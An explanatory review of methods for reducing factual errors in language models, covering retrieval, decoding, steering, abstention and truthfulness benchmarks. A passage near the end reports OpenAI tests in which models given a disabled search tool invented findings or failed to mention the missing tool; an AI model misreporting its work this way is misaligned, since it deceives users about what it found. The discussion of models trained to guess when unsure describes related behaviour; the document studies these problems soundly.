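# Reducing factual errors in language models by enriching or monitoring their text

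## What do these interventions change, and what counts as a factual error?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. People use it to answer questions, summarise documents and draft prose. Its output is almost equally fluent whether true or false, so an invented appointment date reads just like a real one. Most people who build on such a model cannot retrain it, but they can intervene while it runs. Some interventions add to or rewrite the text, for example by including a search result with the question or using a second program to revise the draft. Others monitor for signs of error, such as conflicting answers to the same question, and then alter the course of generation, cut a claim or withhold the answer.

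### How a model produces text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" to show how a language model generates an answer. The software first assembles the input: the user's question, any standing instructions and the earlier conversation. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The network processes the vectors and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. "Charles" should rank high. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If it picked "Charles", "Darwin" is now likely. This repeats until the model produces a special end marker.

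Between input and output the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and word position is an internal state, or activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two operations that update it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms what is already at the position. Both add their result to the state instead of replacing it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts as

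state after a layer = state before it + attention update + feed-forward update.

Because everything is a sum, a vector that an engineer adds at a middle layer carries forward into the layers above.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the final state into a score, or logit, for each candidate token. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In a toy example by Jurafsky and Martin, four candidates to continue "So long and thanks for" have the scores 1.2 ("all"), 0.9 ("the"), 0.1 ("your") and −0.5 ("that"). Softmax turns these into 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software can always take the top candidate, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before applying softmax, it can divide the scores by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5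 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. With random drawing, the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and several error detectors depend on this variation.

No step in this loop checks whether a statement is true. The 0.44 is the probability of a word given the words before it. True continuations are often more likely because the training text contains many true statements, but this link between probability and truth is indirect. Later training on human preferences only partly strengthens it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from a preference dataset in which the preferred answer to whether ketchup is a smoothie is false.

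A mistake early in an answer can also affect what follows. Once a model has written a wrong name, that name is input for every later token, just as the user's question is. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested three models on 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Of the 600 answers, 128 stated a wrong fact and then made at least one further claim based on it. A late intervention may therefore have to correct several sentences.

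### False of the world, or unfaithful to the page

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, opens with an example in which a passage names the previous holder of an office and a user asks who holds it today. Suppose a three-year-old passage names Ruiz as the director of an observatory, but Ruiz left last spring and Lind directs it now. If a model copies "Ruiz" from the passage, its answer is faithful because it agrees with the supplied text, but it is also a factual error, meaning a statement that is false about the world regardless of that text. If the model answers "Lind" from its training, the answer is correct but the passage doesn't support it. If the user instead asks who directs the observatory *according to the document*, "Ruiz" is correct.

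A true statement can also be classed as a hallucination. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. The usual scheme counts the addition as a hallucination because the source doesn't support it, though they note that it may well be accurate.

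The labelling scheme in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) assumes that the source document and outside knowledge do not contradict each other. This is reasonable for judging summaries, but a good score under the scheme is no evidence about the observatory question, where the two do conflict.

A model can also make a factual error without judging the evidence badly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, since credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. By that standard, a model that reads a credible page and answers "Ruiz" has behaved reasonably, but the user still gets the wrong name, which counts as a factual error.

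The word "hallucination" blurs these distinctions. It is most useful when it means a confident statement that is false or unsupported, but usage varies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. A reported fall in "hallucination" may therefore mean fewer false statements, closer agreement with a document, or fewer admissions of doubt that the scoring counted as errors.

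"Misinformation" is used just as loosely. *A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any content that departs from factual accuracy, including fake news and rumours. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) reserves it for false or misleading output without malicious intent. The narrower sense is the relevant one for truthfulness interventions, which address cases where someone asks an honest question and gets a falsehood. Propaganda that a user deliberately requests is a separate problem with separate remedies. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) illustrates the difference with an experiment that sent each of several requests to the ChatGPT of the time 100 times. ChatGPT complied with an undisguised request for misinformation in 5% of attempts. It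 never refused to "write a piece of news", an innocent request that tends to produce invented names, dates and quotations. Disguised malicious requests often succeeded too, but a refusal filter can't prevent errors in the innocent case because there is no malicious request to detect.

### Two kinds of intervention and five places to act

A text-enhancing intervention adds to or rewrites the text that a model reads or delivers, for example with retrieved passages, citations or revised drafts. An observation-based intervention detects signs of likely error during or after generation and acts on them. Both labels are descriptive, and the field has no agreed scheme. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the literature by the stage at which errors arise (data, training or inference) and by whether a work explains, detects, mitigates or prevents them. Alansari and Luqman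 list detection and mitigation methods separately.

Huang sorts methods by what they alter: the input evidence, the token scores, the internal states, the finished claims or the decision to answer. The review assigns 48 works to internal states, 5 to finished claims and 3 to the decision to answer. Huang attributes this imbalance to the review's emphasis on steering, so the counts don't indicate what most researchers study, let alone what companies deploy. All five kinds of intervention can be applied to the observatory question.

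**Input evidence.** In retrieval, the system searches for the observatory's staff page and places it next to the question before generation starts. FreshPrompt does this with search-engine results. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same; only the input and the internal states change. "Lind" can now become the most likely next token because attention can draw the name from the page. If the search returns the three-year-old page instead, the same mechanism produces "Ruiz".

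**Token scores.** Suppose the right page is in the input and the model still leans towards the name it met more often in training. The software can run the model twice, with and without the page, and favour the words that the page made more likely. Huang writes the general form, for a candidate word *w*, as

score(*w*) = *a* · log *p*₊(*w*) − *b* · log *p*₋(*w*)

where *p*₊ is the preferred prediction (here, with the page), *p*₋ is the reference prediction (without it), and *a* and *b* are weights. Take some invented numbers. With the page, "Ruiz" has probability 0.5 and "Lind" 0.4; without it, 0.7 and 0.02. If both weights equal 1, the ranking depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 0.7 for "Ruiz" and 20 for "Lind". "Lind" wins, although "Ruiz" was ahead even with the page present. This comparison, context-aware decoding, measures the influence of the page and nothing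 else. With the outdated page in the input it promotes "Ruiz", and so, as Huang points out, it can raise faithfulness and factual error on the same example.

**Internal states.** Steering changes the model's internal states before the model computes the scores. An engineer collects states from runs in which the model followed a supplied passage and from runs in which it followed its training, then takes the average difference between the two sets as a direction *v*. Adding a multiple of *v* to the state during generation shifts the output towards the passage. A probe, a small classifier that takes internal states as its input, can predict which of the two sources an answer will follow. Neither tool establishes which source is right. The label "observation-based" fits a fixed vector added to every answer only loosely, because the engineer observed the example runs beforehand and the system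 checks nothing when the user asks.

Some methods check claims after the model has drafted them, such as "Ruiz, an astronomer, has directed the observatory since 2015." RARR searches outside the model for evidence about a draft's claims and rewrites those that lack support, while trying to keep the rest. Chain-of-Verification uses only the model, which answers checking questions separately from the draft so that the draft's wording has less influence on the answers.

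An intervention can change whether the system answers. Asked who directs an observatory, the system might draw ten answers and get "Ruiz" six times and "Lind" four times. If its rule requires more agreement than that, it abstains, either by declining to answer or by replying that it does not know. Abstaining prevents a false statement but does not supply the true one. The system can also abstain on only part of an answer, which is more useful than refusing entirely if, for example, the documents give the observatory's location but leave the director in doubt.

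### Combinations, and the question of new information

Working systems often combine these steps. In one design that Huang describes, the model drafts its next sentence and the software checks the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. A low probability triggers a search, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its input. Monitoring determines when to search, and the retrieved text changes what the model writes. Contrastive Decoding with Abstention combines two other steps. It blends token scores from three prompts, one without the passage, one with it and one that calls for abstention, so that a refusal competes with the candidate answers word by word. The model can also trigger a search itself. In systems that use tools, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model can predict a search command like any other output, and the results return as ordinary input.

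Combining interventions makes it harder to tell what caused a gain. If accuracy rises after low confidence triggers a search, the search may have found a missing fact, or the second attempt may have made better use of facts already present. Only some of the five points can bring in outside information.

| Point of intervention | Kind | What the operator needs | New information about the question? |
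|---|---|---|---|
| Input evidence | Text-enhancing | Ordinary text access and a search engine or document collection | Yes, if the search finds it |
| Token scores | Observation-based | The scores themselves, often from two runs | No |
| Internal states | Observation-based | Access to the model's internals, and usually example runs | No |
| Finished claims | Text-enhancing if the system rewrites a claim, observation-based if it deletes a doubtful one | Ordinary text access, plus a source for outside checks | Only if the check consults an outside source |
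| Decision to answer | Observation-based | Often only text access and repeated samples | No |

Suppose the observatory appointed Lind after the model's training ended. The weights then contain no information about the appointment, and without a document that reports it, no reweighting of scores, steering vector or self-check will produce the name except by luck. At most, these methods can reveal doubt about "Ruiz" and prompt the model to abstain. Ten samples that all agree on "Ruiz" would not help either, because they all come from the same weights. If the training text did report the appointment and "Ruiz" merely occurred more often, a change that takes little compute may be enough to recover the correct name. Kim and colleagues test for this by checking whether any rephrasing of the question produces the right answer. Outside text can supply facts that the weights lack, but it also brings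 in whatever is wrong or out of date in it. The first question about any method is therefore whether it adds new information or only changes how the model uses what it already has.

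## How is truthfulness measured?

A reported gain in truthfulness depends on which questions the researchers asked, who or what graded the answers, and how the grading treated "I don't know". Huang concludes from published comparisons that researchers must measure factual correctness, faithfulness, informativeness and coverage (the share of questions a system answers) separately. Most current tests measure one or two of these.

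### Short questions with known answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* from 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model that has learned from popular writing may answer "arthritis", while the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. The test targets falsehoods that people repeat. Obscure names and dates have no popular error to imitate, so a good score is weak evidence that a model gets them right.

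TruthfulQA scores truthfulness and informativeness separately. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false and informative if it helps to settle the question, so "No comment" is truthful but not informative. Without the second score, a model that refused every question would look perfect. If a paper reports only the truthfulness score, a gain may mean that the answers were corrected or that they became vaguer. The best model in the original experiments, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human.

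Many papers use a multiple-choice version instead, which checks whether the model gives the true option the highest probability. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on this version without seeing the questions, by exploiting patterns in the answer options. The original team then released a version with two options per question. The questions and answers have also been on the public web since 2021, so newer models may well have been trained on them. Intervention papers still use TruthfulQA mostly because it allows comparison with older work.

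SimpleQA tests recall of facts that few people have opinions about. Jason Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer, and a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its creators estimated that about 3% of the items were faulty. Errors at that rate hardly matter when models score 40%, but they make scores of 96% and 97% indistinguishable. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) corrected labels, removed near-duplicates and rebalanced the topics to produce the 1,000 questions of *SimpleQA Verified*. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 without search. With web search, models were already answering about 90% of the original SimpleQA correctly in early 2025, so search must be off for the test to measure what a model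 has stored.

### Long answers, claim by claim

A single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" isn't very useful for a biography with thirty true statements and four false ones. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against Wikipedia. "Ruiz, an astronomer, has directed the observatory since 2015" contains three: Ruiz is an astronomer, Ruiz directs the observatory, and the directorship began in 2015. If Wikipedia supports only the first, the sentence scores one third. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 58% on biographies.

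FActScore measures only precision. It doesn't penalize omissions, and it excludes refusals from the average, so a model can raise its score by writing one safe sentence about each famous person and declining to write about anyone else. A paragraph can also be false even if each fact in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) built biographies that mixed true facts about different people with the same name, and FActScore rated them highly.

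LongFact, from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics and comes with a scoring rule that also rewards quantity. If an answer has *S* supported and *N* unsupported facts, then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*), recall = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1,

where *K* is the number of facts a reader is supposed to want. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. The choice of *K* does a lot of work. With *K* = 64, an answer with 20 supported facts and 5 unsupported ones scores 0.45. An answer with 60 supported and 20 unsupported scores 0.83. The second contains four times as many unsupported claims and wins easily. An intervention that deletes doubtful claims can therefore look good on FActScore and poor on LongFact without any change in its behaviour.

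### Detection sets and AUROC

Observation-based interventions need a different kind of test, one that evaluates the detector rather than the writer. A detection set is a list of statements or answers with labels for which are false. The detector gives each one a suspicion score, and the usual summary is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct statement. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three errors score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two correct statements score 0.5 and 0.2. The error has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

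AUROC has the advantage of not requiring a cut-off, but for the same reason it doesn't show how many false alarms an operator should expect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are false, and a detector catches 80% of the false ones while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. It flags 40 false statements and 95 true ones, so about seven in ten of its alarms are wrong. With equal numbers of true and false statements, only one in nine of the same detector's alarms would be wrong.

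How the errors were produced also matters. For most of *HaluEval*'s 35,000 examples, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write plausible wrong answers. A detector may learn to recognise the style of these deliberate falsehoods, which may not resemble the mistakes a model makes when it is trying to answer correctly. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by labelling nearly 18,000 naturally generated responses, but its labels mark disagreement with a supplied source, so they measure faithfulness to that source rather than factual accuracy.

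### How reliable are automatic judges?

Human grading is slow and expensive, so most of these scores come from a model that compares an answer with a reference or with search results. For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues trained a GPT-3 model to judge whether answers were true, and it agreed with human judgments 90–96% of the time. OpenAI has since retired the underlying model, so later papers use replacements, and their scores are not strictly comparable with the older ones.

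FActScore reports an error of under 2% for its automatic scorer. That figure is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole set of biographies, so a true fact marked false and a false fact marked true cancel out. This is fine for ranking models, but it doesn't show how reliably the scorer judges individual claims.

Jerry Wei and colleagues compared individual verdicts from their judge, SAFE, with those of human annotators. SAFE searches Google for each fact and decides whether the results support it. It agreed with the annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If SAFE was right whenever it agreed with the annotators, it was wrong on about 7% of all facts (24% of the 28% on which they disagreed). Any mistakes it shared with the annotators would raise that figure.

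Judging errors at that rate can make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false, and the judge flags 90% of the false claims but also 5% of the true ones. The measured error rate is then 9.25%. If an intervention halves the false claims to 2.5%, the measured rate falls to 7.1%, a reduction of only 23%. A judge can also exaggerate an improvement, for instance if it scores answers as more truthful because they are more cautious or better formatted.

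Many papers on detecting errors decided whether an answer was wrong by counting the words it shared with a reference answer, a measure called ROUGE. A correct answer in different words could therefore count as an error. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) replaced ROUGE with a model judge that agreed more closely with people, and the performance of some established detectors fell by as much as 45.9%. They also found that simple rules based on response length could rival complex detectors.

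### Counting the answers a system withholds

A system that can decline to answer needs at least two numbers. Coverage, *C*, is the share of questions it answers. The error among answered questions, P(error | answered), is the share of those answers that are wrong. Together they give a third number:

error per question asked = *C* × P(error | answered).

Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions.

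| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Withheld | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy (right, of all questions) | 70% | 60% |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Error among answered questions | 30% | 14.3% |
| Error per question asked | 30% | 10% |

B has lower accuracy than A but makes a third as many errors, so anyone who looks only at accuracy will prefer A. The F1 score used with SimpleQA, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, is nearly the same for both, at 70.0 for A and 70.6 for B.

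Which system is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, A scores 70 − 30*k* and B scores 60 − 10*k*. They tie at *k* = 0.5, and B wins when *k* is higher. B might be A with its 30 least certain answers withheld, of which 10 would have been right and 20 wrong. Withholding them lowers P(error | answered) without adding any knowledge, so a fall in that rate is not evidence that an intervention has made a model better informed. A fair comparison holds coverage equal or reports errors at several levels of coverage.

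### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis built *AA-Omniscience* (2025) around this trade-off. The test launched in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, on a scale from −100 to 100. System A would get 40 and System B would get 50. At launch, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

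The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which has an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions on which the model stated something wrong, out of those it failed to answer correctly. System A's rate is 30/30, or 100%, and System B's is 10/40, or 25%. One in seven of B's answers is false, although readers could take the 25% to mean that a quarter of them are.

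The rankings have changed considerably since the launch. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, although its name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can probably answer few of the questions correctly, but it can still have a low hallucination rate by declining to answer the rest.

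Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be estimated from the two published figures. If 79% of its answers were right and its net score was 67, about 12% were wrong. Dividing that 12% by the 21% that were not correct gives a hallucination rate of about 57% (between 51% and 63%, given the rounding). A hypothetical cautious model that gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, gets 24 wrong and withholds 576 has a hallucination rate of 24/600, or 4%, and a net score of 37.6. It makes far fewer errors than Fable 5.2 but leaves more than half the questions unanswered.

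The hallucination rate can rise while errors fall. If a model goes from 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 withheld answers to 90 right, 5 wrong and 5 withheld, its errors halve but its hallucination rate doubles from 25% to 50%. Artificial Analysis overstates what the rate measures in describing it as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. If a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, a well-calibrated model that is 80% sure should answer. One in five such answers will be wrong, and the rate counts each as a failure to abstain. The rate is a useful measure of caution among models that know similar amounts, but a poor way to compare models whose knowledge differs greatly.

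The benchmark has fewer problems with saturation and leakage than TruthfulQA. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed. Artificial Analysis has published 10% of the questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the two parts correlated at 0.991, and scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower. If developers had trained on the public answers, the public scores should be higher.

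### Does accuracy-only scoring teach models to guess?

The best-known argument for penalising errors comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The first of its two parts concerns initial training on text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them if they are missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from this. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur exactly once, then after this stage a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text itself contains no errors.

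The second part explains why later training doesn't remove it either. On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who compete on such tests will select models that guess when they are unsure.

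Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience. At 0.75 the penalty is 3, and at 0.9 it is 9. Under this scheme a medical test and a pub quiz can ask for different degrees of caution, and the model knows which is in force.

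OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, illustrated the point with two of its models on SimpleQA. Republic World (2025) reported that the older o4-mini was more accurate but had an error rate of 75%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini had 22% accuracy and far fewer errors. OpenAI's full figures show that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and withheld an answer on 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and withheld an answer on 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first by two points. The coverage formula also shows a weakness in the newer model, which answered 48% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong.

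Xing (2025), writing in *The Conversation*, objected that the proposal would ruin the product. Xing argued that if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, users would leave for something more confident, and that estimating confidence properly also takes computing power. The objection suggests that better benchmarks may not change what companies release, because users also favor confident answers, but it doesn't refute the argument about scoring.

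Showing that guessing raises scores also doesn't show how much hallucination it causes. OpenAI conceded part of this in its post, which Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* quotes: "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". Nobody has retrained a frontier model under both scoring rules and published the difference. The case for penalizing wrong answers is also weaker outside factual recall. Artificial Analysis, which shares the diagnosis, notes that an attempt that might fail is often useful in programming, where the user can run the code. A user who asks for someone's birthday usually can't test the answer that way.

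### Tests closer to ordinary use

Truthfulness can be measured on people's real questions, which are less tidy than benchmark questions. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, removed identifying details, and had the new models answer. OpenAI measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

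These conversations were selected because an earlier model failed on them, so they are not a sample of ordinary traffic, as OpenAI states. This selection tends to favour any newer model, because some of the original errors were bad luck and the same model would have avoided them on a second attempt. The conversations also contain only mistakes that somebody noticed. A user who accepts an invented appointment date never flags it, and such unnoticed errors are the most likely to do damage.

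OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August update, extended the method by adding two sets of prompts to the user-flagged conversations, one from fact-heavy conversations and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access graded the answers both by claim and by response. The updated Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller Luna cut them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, used only the user-flagged conversations and reported substantially fewer errors for Astra than for Sol, especially at the fastest settings. It also warned that error rates on this set should be much higher than in real use. Two October cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum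 to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), use the test again.

A representative sample can contain too few errors for a mediocre judge to count. In the July card, OpenAI also took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow such use of their data, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. An automatic judge then checked the replies for several kinds of misbehaviour, including fabricated facts. OpenAI did not regard the increases it saw as particularly high-risk, because fabricated facts were very rare and the judge was less precise for them than for other categories. Precision is hard to achieve when errors are rare, as with the 50 false statements among 1,000. The flagged conversations contain plenty of errors, but they are unrepresentative.

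Fact-checkers can supply questions that no benchmark contains yet. In August 2026 the British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. Corrections to the older misconceptions in TruthfulQA are widely available, but a week-old rumour may have no correction online, or one that the model fails to find or use.

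A single headline percentage deserves particular suspicion. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark may measure false claims about the model itself rather than about the world, because the page lists it among the alignment results and says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which is roughly the ratio of the two scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that the figure dropped from 4.2% to 2% and returned to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and to noise of a few percentage points, which is as large as the figure itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't even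 give the number of test items. If there were 500, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be eleven answers.

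## Does adding retrieved text make answers more accurate?

Search usually makes answers more accurate. It helps most with recent or obscure facts, which the model's weights may not contain, and less with subjects the model already answers questions about accurately. On some hard questions, search doesn't improve accuracy.

### From question to passage

A retrieval system forms a query, ranks passages by how well they match it, adds the best ones to the model's input, and has the model generate an answer. In the simplest systems, the query is the user's exact question. Other systems have the model rewrite the question first, so that "Who runs it now?" becomes "current director of the observatory".

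Older ranking methods count the words that query and passage share and give rare words more weight. Newer ones use an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a single vector, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the query vector *q* and the passage vector *d*:

score = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|).

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the query is (0.6, 0.8) and the observatory's staff page is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.96. A page about telescope mirrors at (1, 0) scores 0.6 and ranks lower. The score reflects a page's topic, not its date or whether it is true. The three-year-old page that names Ruiz therefore also scores about 0.96, because its wording is almost the same as the current page's.

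The software then puts the top passages next to the question, and the model generates an answer as usual, so the answer may not draw on them.

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) built a simple and influential version called FreshPrompt. It sends the question to Google unchanged and collects the ordinary results, the answer box, related questions and replies from question-and-answer sites. Each item becomes a short record with its source, date, title and a text snippet. The software sorts the records from oldest to newest, keeps the most recent ten and puts the question after them, so the latest evidence is closest to where the answer begins. Five worked examples at the top of the prompt show how to reason over records that disagree. FreshPrompt needs one search and one run of the model.

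### FreshPrompt and GPT-4

Vu and colleagues wrote FreshQA to test this. Its test set has 500 questions in four equal groups. The answers in the first group never change, those in the second change over several years, and those in the third change within a year. The fourth group has questions with false premises, such as one about the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. The researchers graded every response twice. Under relaxed grading, a response is correct if its main answer is right. Strict grading also requires every other claim in the response to be right and current.

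In April 2023, FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's score from 28.6% to 75.6% under strict grading and from 46.4% to 77.8% under relaxed grading. Google's answer box or top snippet alone scored 39.6% under strict grading, so the model wasn't just copying Google's answer.

Some of these gains came from answering questions that GPT-4 had previously declined, rather than from correcting false answers. Without search, it refused to answer 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts, and both grading schemes give a refusal no credit. For facts from before 2022, search added 30.5 points under strict grading but only 9.9 under relaxed grading. GPT-4 already got most of the main answers right on these questions, and search mainly helped with the rest of what it wrote.

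The number of records affected accuracy more than anything else the researchers varied. Strict accuracy rose from 61.4% with one record to 70.6% with five, 75.6% with ten and 77.6% with fifteen, so later records added less. Most of the total gain came from adding the first record, although that step also introduced the worked examples.

### Searching more than once

One query is enough if the question names what to look for. To answer "Where did the observatory's director study?", however, the system must find the director's name before it can search for the degree. Self-Ask prompts the model with worked examples to write a sub-question ("Who directs the observatory?"), look up the answer and then write the next sub-question. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches, so each result can change the next query. Huang points out that with either method, a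 wrong linking fact makes every later search about the wrong subject. If the first search wrongly returns "Ruiz", the second may find Ruiz's university, and the final answer will be wrong even though it is well documented.

Vu and colleagues ran Self-Ask with GPT-4 on FreshQA to compare it with FreshPrompt. On questions that need several steps, Self-Ask raised strict accuracy from 25.9% to 55.6%, but FreshPrompt reached 66.7% with a single search. This is weak evidence against splitting questions up, because FreshPrompt also gave the model more evidence and Self-Ask used a prompt written for other tests.

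Another approach, best known from a method called FLARE, searches only when a drafted sentence contains a low-probability word. Suppose the draft is "Ruiz has directed the observatory since 2015", with a probability of 0.9 for "Ruiz" and 0.3 for "2015". With a threshold of 0.5, the date triggers a search. The system can leave the date out of the query so that a wrong guess doesn't affect the results, then rewrite the sentence. But the false name stays in the query because the model was confident about it. The search may still find the correct name, Lind, or it may return a page about when Ruiz was appointed. If the model had been equally confident about the date, the system would not have searched. Searching from a complete draft gives the search engine more context but, as Huang notes, also puts more unsupported assumptions into the query.

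Training has largely replaced such rules in current models, which learn when to search, which results to open and whether to search again. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the models both to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when answering from memory, because ChatGPT has browsing on by default but many requests from other companies' software do not use it. In a test of such a model, "browsing on" therefore means that the model could search, though it may have answered some questions without doing so.

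A search tool can also break. OpenAI gave models tasks that required browsing while the tool was disabled or returned errors. Its older reasoning model o3 responded deceptively in 61% of cases, for instance by inventing findings, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. In a similar OpenAI test a year later, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did.

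### Why a system with search can still be wrong

Suppose the system answers "Ruiz" even though search was on. The search may have missed the current staff page. It may have returned both pages, and the model relied on the old one. Or the right page may have been in the input, but the model ignored it and gave the name it had learned in training. The wrong answer is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Huang describes an experiment for telling the cases apart.

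- **The passage was not found.** Bypass the search and put a verified passage directly into the input. If the answer changes to "Lind", the search was at fault.
- **The model trusted the wrong source.** Replace the passage with a plausible false one and keep everything else the same. If the answer follows the false passage, the model is not using its other knowledge to reject bad evidence.
- **The model ignored the right passage.** Keep the passage but move it to a different place in an otherwise identical prompt. If accuracy changes, having the passage in the input was not enough.

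Snippet order had a small effect in the FreshQA experiments. GPT-4 scored 74.8% with the newest snippets last and 72.4% with them in random order, a difference of 12 questions out of 500.

A short formula shows how much each fault costs. Let *r* be the share of questions for which the search finds a useful passage, *u* the accuracy when it does, and *m* the accuracy when it returns only unhelpful pages. Then

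accuracy with search = *r* · *u* + (1 − *r*) · *m*.

As an invented example, if *r* is 0.8, *u* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.4, accuracy with search is 80%. If the model gets 60% right unaided, search adds 20 points. A perfect search engine would raise accuracy to 90%. Teaching the model to disregard unhelpful pages, so that *m* rose to the unaided 0.6, would raise it only to 84%.

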